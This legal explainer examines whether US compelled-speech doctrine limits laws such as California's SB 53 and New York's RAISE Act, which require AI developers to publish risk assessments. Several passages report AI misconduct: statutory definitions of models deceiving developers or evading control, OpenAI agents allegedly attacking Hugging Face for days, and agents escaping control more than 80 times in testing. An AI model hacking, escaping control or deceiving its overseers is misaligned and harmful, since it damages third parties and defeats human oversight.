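# Compelled-speech limits on laws requiring AI companies to disclose risk judgments

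## What does the First Amendment say about forcing a company to speak?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts read that freedom as including a right to stay silent, so a law that orders someone to make a statement raises much the same problem as a law that forbids one. This compelled-speech doctrine grew out of disputes over flag salutes, licence plates and charity appeals. It matters for artificial intelligence because US states have begun to require developers to publish information about the risks of their systems, as California's SB 53 does for the most powerful models.

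A law might require an AI company to publish its newest model's score on a particular safety test. That score is a factual disclosure, meaning a statement that someone can check against records or measurements, in this case the company's own test records. Another law might require the company to state how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. That probability is a risk judgment, because it rests on prediction or evaluation as well as on recorded fact. Someone has to decide which scenarios to take seriously and how far to trust the safeguards, and two careful engineers at the same company could reach very different estimates.

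Courts are more likely to accept the law about the score. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, therefore advise legislators to write disclosure rules that ask for facts rather than judgments. That's good advice, although the First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to state facts.

### A right to say nothing

The First Amendment restrains only the government, including state governments, because courts apply it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A state legislature's demand that an AI company disclose a risk estimate therefore raises a constitutional question, while an investor's demand to see the same estimate before investing does not.

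Companies also have the right not to be forced to speak. Pacific Gas & Electric, a private utility in California, sent customers a newsletter with their bills, and the state ordered it to include a consumer group's material in the envelopes as well. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that California could not make the utility carry speech it disagreed with. The Court relied on that case again in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Being a corporation therefore does not put an AI developer at a disadvantage at the outset, and the kind of speech the state demands matters much more.

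The free speech objection to compelled speech is older than the modern cases. According to the law-review article *The Law of Compelled Speech*, the first state statute that a court struck down on free speech grounds required employers to give dismissed workers a letter stating the reason for the dismissal. The Georgia Supreme Court made that ruling in 1894.

The standard modern authority is *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), a case about a licence plate. New Hampshire required passenger cars to display the state motto, "Live Free or Die". George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness, objected to the motto on religious and political grounds and covered it with tape. The state prosecuted him three times in five weeks, and he spent 15 days in jail after refusing to pay the fines. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects the right to refrain from speaking as well as the right to speak,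 and that the state could not turn a private car into a "mobile billboard" for its message. New Hampshire argued that the motto helped police to recognise passenger plates, but the Court answered that police could already recognise them by their pattern of letters and numbers.

Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the state had not made the Maynards *say* anything, because a driver with a state plate does not appear to assert that the motto is true. This objection has some force for a licence plate, but it would have much less for an AI company required to publish a risk estimate under its own name, since readers would naturally take the estimate for the company's view.

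The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988) is a more difficult precedent for disclosure laws than *Wooley*, because it involved only a number rather than an ideological slogan. A study had found that North Carolina's largest professional fundraisers kept well over half of what they raised. The state then required every professional fundraiser to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what average percentage of the past year's receipts had reached the charities.

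The Court struck the requirement down even though nobody disputed that the percentage was a fact. The justices reasoned that making people say what they otherwise would not changes the content of their speech, and that when speech is fully protected, it does not matter whether the added words are opinion or fact. They gave the example of a law requiring anyone who speaks in favour of a government project to begin by stating the average cost overrun on similar projects. Even if the figure were accurate and useful to the audience, the law would still burden the speech.

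North Carolina replied that the share of donations a fundraiser keeps is a commercial matter. The Court was willing to assume so, but held that information about that share lost its commercial character once the state tied it inextricably to a charity's appeal. The Court also said the state had less restrictive options. It could collect financial reports from fundraisers and publish them itself, or it could prosecute fraud. In a footnote, the Court added that purely commercial speech is more open to compelled disclosure.

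A law about test scores depends on that footnote. The state is in a good position to require a score if the score is a fact and the statement containing it counts as commercial speech, but being a fact is not enough by itself. A state defending an AI law could try to distinguish *Riley* by arguing that the fundraisers had to interrupt their own pitch, often on a doorstep, while a report on a website interrupts nobody. That distinction is fair, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, has since cited *Riley* against a law that required reports to the state's attorney general.

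### What counts as commercial speech

The outcome of these cases depends mostly on two classifications. Courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what the speaker says. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skip meetings at which the employer gives its opinion on religion or politics. The judges treated the law as content-based because whether it applied depended on the topic of the meeting, and on 29 October 2026 they kept it blocked. A law that compels a statement is normally content-based too, because the legislature has chosen what the speaker must talk about.

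The other question is whether the speech is commercial. Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, such as a price list or an ordinary advertisement. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for letting the state regulate the content of such speech. Sellers know their products and can judge whether their claims are accurate, and the profit motive makes commercial speech hardy enough to survive some overregulation.

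A lot of what companies publish falls outside that core. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983), a condom manufacturer wanted to mail unsolicited material to the public despite a federal ban on unsolicited advertising for contraceptives. Some of the material was drugstore flyers, but it also included an eight-page pamphlet on venereal disease that named the manufacturer only at the bottom of the last page. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that the pamphlets were advertisements, that they referred to a product, and that the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single feature would have been enough, but together they strongly supported calling the pamphlets commercial speech, even though the pamphlets also discussed a serious public issue. The Court added that not every feature has to be present in every case.

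These are the *Bolger* factors, and they fit a compelled risk report rather badly. Such a report usually refers to a product, but it isn't an advertisement in any ordinary sense, and the company's economic motive is doubtful if it publishes only because a statute requires it to. But the Ninth Circuit treats the factors as guideposts rather than a checklist, and it has accepted as commercial some speech that proposes no sale, including contract negotiations and warnings at the point of sale. This speech all communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. *Bolger* also poses a risk for states, because a company keeps full protection when it comments directly on public issues, and whether advanced AI might cause a disaster is plainly a public issue.

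### Three levels of review

Having classified the speech, a court picks a test. Judges call the tests levels of scrutiny, and there are three that matter here.

Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. If a less restrictive alternative would achieve the same purpose, the legislature has to use it. Courts start by presuming the law unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* describes the test as very difficult to satisfy in practice.

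Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, using the standard test from *Central Hudson*. A court first checks that the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, because the state may ban commercial speech that fails either condition. The government must then show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Some laws pass this test, but many fail. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest, for example, but still struck down New York's ban on advertising by electric utilities to promote the use of electricity.

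The most lenient level is the Zauderer test, which covers required commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides this test applies.

So the main dispute is often over which test to use. In the Ninth Circuit case *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law, AB 587. Among other things, the law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The trial judge conceded that these reports did not fit easily into the usual definition of commercial speech, but applied the Zauderer test anyway and found that the law would probably be upheld. The judge reasoned that the companies only had to describe their existing policies and that the burden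 was acceptable.

About eight months later, the appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny and reversed the lower court. California did not argue that the reporting rules could survive strict scrutiny.

A court's choice of scrutiny level can also favour the government. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Texas law requiring proof of age for access to sexual material that is obscene to minors. It applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny and upheld the law.

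### Attacking a whole law, before trial

A company can challenge a law as it applies to that company alone, or it can bring a facial challenge, which attacks the law across its applications. Trade associations tend to prefer facial challenges because a win helps every member, but these challenges have been harder to win since *Moody*.

That case concerned Florida and Texas laws on how large internet platforms moderate their users' posts. Two appeals courts had reached opposite results while thinking mainly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The U.S. Supreme Court set both rulings aside. A court hearing a facial challenge must first work out everything the law covers. Did these laws reach direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments between friends on Venmo? The court must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against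 the rest. Only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones does the law fall as a whole. (Outside speech cases the bar is higher still: the challenger normally has to show that the law has no valid application.)

The requirements for facial challenges in *Moody* may not be much of an obstacle when a disclosure rule is narrow. Two months after *Moody*, the Ninth Circuit allowed X's facial challenge because every company covered by the reporting rules would face the same constitutional problem. A law that requires a handful of AI developers to answer the same question about catastrophe looks similar. A statute that imposes many duties is harder to strike down entirely, and courts may review its provisions separately. In *X Corp.*, the court ruled only on the provisions tied to the contested categories. It left open whether California could require companies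 to file the text of their terms of service, and X had not appealed the issue of whether companies must post those terms publicly.

Nearly all the rulings that bear on AI disclosure decide requests for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. In speech cases, a challenger that meets the first requirement generally meets most of the others, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm.

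An early ruling is a prediction, made before trial and often with limited evidence. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held on 9 November 2026 that some requirements of California's climate disclosure laws *likely* violated the First Amendment. A state that loses at this stage may still win with better evidence. An early win isn't final either. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's law on disclosing AI training data, but cautioned in the same ruling that xAI, the company suing, had a distinct possibility of eventually winning.

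An appeals court's reading of the law affects more cases than the injunction itself. The Ninth Circuit covers California and eight other western states. Its published opinions bind the federal trial courts there and its own later three-judge panels, unless a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court changes the rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and a federal suit against a California AI statute would normally start in a trial court under the Ninth Circuit. Courts in the Ninth Circuit may find other circuits' rulings persuasive but don't have to follow them. The trial judge in *X Corp.* had followed the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, but the Ninth Circuit said those courts had considered a different kind of disclosure. New York's RAISE Act imposes duties similar to SB 53's, but a challenge to it would ordinarily go to the Second Circuit,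 which is free to disagree with the Ninth.

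## What do AI risk disclosure laws require companies to say?

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, deal with catastrophic AI risk. Both require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results. A company probably can't do that without expressing some judgment about risk, although it chooses the method and the wording. Neither law requires a company to state the probability that its model will cause a disaster. Most of the other duties concern records, or policies that the company has already written down.

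### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An alert from the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

The enacted text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter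 for compelled speech fall only on large developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions.

Nearly everything else depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

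- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, and it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

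The statute gives exact figures for casualties and dollar losses but none for likelihood. The company has to decide how probable a billion-dollar cyberattack must be before the risk is "material," though a court or the attorney general could later disagree.

### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish on its website a written safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Some are organisational, such as following industry standards, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output). Others concern the danger more directly, such as how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it checks whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards it then applies. The framework must also cover the risks from models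 that the company uses only in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the developer. It prescribes no tests and sets no maximum level of risk. But once the developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it and can face a penalty if it doesn't. The developer must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it.

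The other public document is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report resembles a product label, listing the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

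The requirement to summarise results is probably the part of SB 53 most exposed to a compelled-speech challenge, because both facts and risk judgments look like "results" of an assessment. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help with virology problems, and the model solves 70% of them. That score is a fact. The company then concludes that a model with this score is still below its threshold for weapons assistance, which is a risk judgment. California could argue that the company has already reached this conclusion, so reporting it only discloses a fact about the company. The company could answer that it must now publish, under its own name, an opinion it might have preferred to keep private.

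California's reply is stronger if companies are free not to assess risk in the first place, but a court would probably conclude that SB 53 calls for large developers to form a view of the risk and then summarise it. The statute isn't perfectly clear, because it doesn't explicitly require developers to assess each model for catastrophic risk. A developer need only describe how it "approaches" doing so and summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, so a company might try publishing a framework that commits it to very little. The text makes that hard to defend, because the framework must also describe safeguards based on the results of assessments and a review of those assessments before release.

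Companies may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What companies must tell the state

Some reports go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These summaries contain much the same kind of judgment as the public ones, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

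All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The standard report includes the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident.

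Those reasons are not always a matter of record, because the definition covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

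Reporting a death is a factual disclosure, but a company makes a risk judgment when it decides whether an episode of deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. It has about two weeks to decide.

The definition is also narrow. According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, called this a mistake. A break-in that injures no one and costs far less than a billion dollars can easily fall outside the first three categories, and the fourth requires deception aimed at the developer.

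### False statements, employees and penalties

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. These rules restrict speech, but they interact with the law's compelled disclosures, because a large developer has to publish risk assessments and the state can then seek a penalty if it considers one misleading. The statute exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but badly reasoned risk estimate could still lead to a court dispute over whether it was reasonable.

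The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law, it may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An employee's warning may well be a risk judgment, but the employee gives it voluntarily. The rules require little speech from the company itself. It must notify these employees of their rights, and a large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

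SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation of its disclosure rules, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can seek them, and only from large developers. The law has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one duty, the rest can stay in force.

In California's best-known case against an AI developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over attacks by its AI agents that summer, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes on its first page, rather than leading with SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies, conduct of the kind SB 53 addresses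 for catastrophic risk. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The state may have to keep relying on subpoenas for such details when incidents fall outside SB 53's narrow definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the original text with California's wording. The two states' laws are now practically the same in their definitions of catastrophic risk and large frontier developer, their framework and transparency report requirements, and their ban on misleading statements.

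The amended text from the New York State Senate still differs from California's law in a few ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the company approaches it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners, offices and contact persons, and renew it every two years. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower rules.

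The most important difference for compelled speech may be that New York could later require more explicit risk judgments without passing a new statute. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would promote safety and transparency. Senator Gounardes has also introduced a bill in the New York State Senate that would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. That bill would regulate the safety practices themselves, while the present act mainly requires companies to describe their practices and follow them.

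### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year of enactment. The bill would cover more companies than the state laws do. It would apply to a company that passes the 10^26 threshold, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or offers a model that performs well at tasks posing a significant risk to security, public health or several other interests. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

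The bill would mostly require facts: a summary of training data sources, the computing power used, and the model's performance on standard benchmarks. Companies would also describe the precautions a model takes with risky questions, such as those about weapons, medicine or elections. The bill goes further by requiring them to describe each model's "foreseen limitations or risks." Unlike the state laws, it attaches no casualty or damage threshold to that phrase. The phrase might cover only risks the company has already foreseen, which would make the requirement more like reporting existing knowledge, but the FTC would have to settle this in its rules. The bill also doesn't list trade secrets as a permitted ground for redaction, so companies might object to it more strongly than to SB 53.

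LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 26 March 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a separate bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models.

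### Which duties call for a judgment

The table sorts the duties into recorded facts, existing policies, contingency plans, and risk judgments. Some duties mix two kinds, usually because a policy or record includes a judgment.

| What the company must provide | Law | Audience | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, output types, website and contact route | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Recorded fact |
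| Intended uses and restrictions on use | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Existing policy |
| Framework: standards, outside assessors, security of weights, internal governance | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Existing policy |
| Framework: safeguards, review before release, incident response, future updates | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Plan |
| Framework: capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Existing policy containing a risk judgment |
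| Framework: assessing and managing risk from internal use | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Existing policy and plan |
| Justification for changing the framework | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Existing policy, often with a risk judgment |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Risk judgment, with recorded facts such as scores |
| Role of outside evaluators and other steps taken | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Recorded fact |
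| Description of redactions and reasons for them | SB 53, RAISE | Public | Recorded fact, sometimes with a risk judgment |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | SB 53, RAISE | State only | Risk judgment |
| Incident date, description and link to internal use | SB 53, RAISE | State only | Recorded fact |
| Reasons an incident qualifies as critical | SB 53, RAISE | State only | Recorded fact or risk judgment, depending on the incident |
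| Warning of imminent danger to life | SB 53, RAISE | Appropriate authority | Risk judgment |
| Notice of whistleblower rights and updates on complaints | SB 53 | Employees | Recorded fact |
| Owners, offices and contact persons | RAISE | State | Recorded fact |
| Training data, computing power, benchmark results, past edits | H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Public or FTC | Recorded fact |
| Intended purposes, data governance, precautions, incident procedures, alignment with standards | H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Public or FTC | Existing policy |
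| Foreseen limitations or risks | H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Public or FTC | Risk judgment |

The judgments matter more than their share of the rows suggests. Readers who want to know whether a model is dangerous will learn far more from the summary of its risk assessments than from its release date. The duties most useful to the public are therefore often the most open to a First Amendment objection.

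### What legislators softened, and what companies already published

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. A California Legislature analysis shows that the Assembly added the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act to SB 53 by amendment on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability before it passed.

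New York scaled back its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version required developers to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also required appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act omits both duties. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. They replaced the original threshold of $100 million in computing spending, described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, with California's revenue test.

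Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul's stated objection to the original act was that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection concerned vagueness and burden rather than speech. The two deleted duties covered record-keeping and conduct, and neither required a company to publish an opinion. The amendments made the act easier for industry to comply with, but they probably did little to protect it from a compelled-speech challenge, because companies must still publish risk summaries.

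In nearly identical findings, both legislatures stated that the major developers had voluntarily created and published safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. Both called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" disclosure. The existing voluntary disclosure helps the states argue that the burden is small. The constitutional question remains, however, because a company that publishes voluntarily can also stop, or leave out conclusions it finds awkward.

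### The federal government's position

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify, among others, laws that may force developers to disclose information "in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". The order also required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. States with laws that Commerce identifies as onerous could lose some federal broadband money.

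The only state law the order singles out is Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination; it does not name SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It also does not decide whether any disclosure law is unconstitutional, which only a court can do. The order does not oppose disclosure itself, since it directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that the industry similarly wants to comply with one federal guideline instead of several state rules. But a federal standard would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, so if California can't compel a risk judgment, the federal government can't either.

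As of early December 2026, there is no reported Justice Department suit against SB 53.

### Has anyone sued?

No company or trade association appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on free speech grounds. The closest case is xAI's suit over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the denial of an injunction.

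The lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks, and SB 53 lets them choose most of the content, so they may see little to gain from suing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the law before it passed but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. A developer with less interest in publishing risk assessments could sue, especially if the attorney general sought a penalty over an assessment's conclusions.

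## When may the state require a business to state plain facts?

If a developer sues over SB 53, California will probably ask the court to apply the Zauderer test, because most disclosure laws survive it. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's newspaper advertisement that failed to mention costs.

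### An advertisement that left out the costs

In the spring of 1982 Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, ran an advertisement in 36 newspapers to find women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement showed a drawing of the device and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. It drew more than 200 inquiries, and Zauderer filed lawsuits for 106 women.

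Ohio's Office of Disciplinary Counsel, which brings misconduct charges against lawyers, accepted that the drawing and the legal information were accurate. It objected, among other things, that the advertisement did not tell clients they would have to pay the costs of the case, such as court charges, even if they lost. Lawyers distinguish these costs from their fees, but many readers would have thought they would owe nothing if they lost. The Ohio Supreme Court publicly reprimanded Zauderer.

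The U.S. Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish him for the drawing or for giving truthful legal advice. But it upheld the reprimand for leaving out the costs.

Zauderer had argued that a state should have to justify a required statement as it would a ban. The Court disagreed, because a ban keeps information from the public and Ohio had only required lawyers to provide somewhat more of it. The justices acknowledged that compelled speech can be as bad as censorship, and cited *Wooley*, the licence plate case. But in their view Ohio had required facts about the terms on which a lawyer was offering his services, and was not telling anyone what to believe about politics or religion.

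The Court then reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers. That rationale gives little protection to a seller who wants to withhold facts, so the Court called Zauderer's interest in doing so "minimal." Later disclosure laws have relied most on this reasoning.

This made the state's task much easier. The risk that readers would misunderstand the advertisement was obvious, so Ohio did not need a survey to prove it. The state also did not have to show that no gentler method would work or that its rule dealt with every part of the problem, two points on which laws often fail under stricter tests.

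Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed that Ohio could require lawyers to mention costs, but thought the majority exaggerated the difference between forcing speech and forbidding it. Ohio also seemed to want Zauderer to publish his percentage rate, and perhaps the full terms of his fee arrangement. Brennan found no evidence that leaving out the rate had misled anyone. The full terms ran to several pages of contract, far longer than the advertisement, and he thought requiring them would plainly be too burdensome. So even if a state can require a business to disclose one fact, it may not be able to require everything else on the subject.

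### What the state has to show

Courts have turned the opinion into a list of requirements. The statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, it must be reasonably related to a legitimate state aim, and the duty to make it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

In *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a federal rule that required meat labels to give the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. These statements were clearly factual. The meat industry disliked the cost, because packers could no longer use one simple label for animals of different origins processed on the same day, but it did not dispute that the labels would be true.

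It's harder to decide whether a warning about risk is factual. In 2015 San Francisco passed an ordinance requiring some advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that the drinks contribute to "obesity, diabetes, and tooth decay." The industry challenged it in *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2019. Judge Christen, writing separately for herself and Chief Judge Thomas, concluded that the warning was not purely factual because "diabetes" includes type 1 diabetes, and the city had not shown any link between sugary drinks and that form of the disease.

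San Francisco answered that people would understand the warning to mean type 2 diabetes, and to describe the health of the community rather than of each drinker. Christen thought a public health message had to be accurate for people who know little about medicine, so the court should read it literally. Even adding "may" would not have made the warning true of type 1 diabetes.

A legislature that writes its own warning about AI risk could easily make the same mistake. A warning that frontier models can help amateurs build biological weapons might be accurate for one model and wrong for another, or wrong for the same model once its developer adds better safeguards. A law that makes each company report its own test results avoids this problem, because the company supplies the facts.

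The D.C. Circuit readily found that the labels met the requirement that a compelled disclosure be "uncontroversial." The industry objected to the word "slaughtered," but the rule let sellers write "harvested" instead. The judges noted that a statement might be controversial because people dispute its accuracy or for some other reason, and they found neither problem with the labels. Since 2018, courts have made this requirement considerably harder to meet.

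The statement must also concern what the company sells. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who concurred in the judgment in *American Meat Institute*, gave the example of a law requiring a cigarette warning on every food package. The warning would be true but unrelated to the food. In the San Francisco case, Judge Ikuta wanted to limit the test further, to the terms on which a business offers its services, and objected that a soft drink is a product rather than a service. Her colleagues did not adopt that reading.

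A safety score for a model on sale would probably meet this requirement. It's less clear whether a statement about a model used only inside the company would. SB 53 frameworks must cover such models too. California could argue that in-house use affects the safety of everything the company sells, but the company may never offer that model to customers.

### What counts as a good enough reason

A required disclosure is almost always reasonably connected to the goal of informing people. If the state wants shoppers to know where their meat comes from, making the seller tell them will help. The D.C. Circuit therefore did not ask for detailed proof that the labels would work, and focused on whether the government had a good enough reason for wanting shoppers to know.

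The court found several government interests in requiring origin labels. Congress had required them on various imported goods since 1890. In one survey, 71 to 73 percent of consumers said they would pay for the information, although the court pointed out that respondents did not actually have to pay. The labels could also limit the damage to the market if a disease outbreak came from one country. The court found these interests substantial when taken together, so it did not decide whether a weaker interest would have been enough. The Ninth Circuit's version of the test also requires a substantial interest.

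Kavanaugh worried that if giving people information were a sufficient interest, every disclosure law would pass, because they all do that. Some customers might want to know whether a doctor has performed an abortion, or which party a shop's owners support, but he did not think their curiosity could justify forcing anyone to tell them. He voted to uphold the labels because of a long tradition of helping American farmers and ranchers against foreign competitors.

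AI disclosure laws have no comparable history. But Kavanaugh also listed health and safety among the traditional reasons for required disclosures, and a state worried about mass casualties has a better argument than one that only wants to satisfy curiosity. That argument is weaker when the particular disclosure has little connection to safety. California could easily explain why the public should know how a model performed on a test of weapons knowledge, but would have more trouble explaining why public safety depends on a list of the model's supported languages. It could instead defend that list as ordinary product information.

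### How large can a warning be?

A law that requires a business to state a true fact can still be unconstitutional if the required statement overwhelms the company's own message. San Francisco's warning for drink advertisements had to fill at least 20 percent of the ad, inside a rectangular border. The rule covered places such as billboards, posters and the sides of buses, but not television, newspapers or the drinks' packaging.

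A trial judge refused to block the ordinance. The Ninth Circuit reheard the case en banc, with eleven judges instead of the usual three, and all of them voted to reverse. Seven relied only on the burden the ordinance placed on businesses. They held that the city had the burden of proof and that its evidence fell short.

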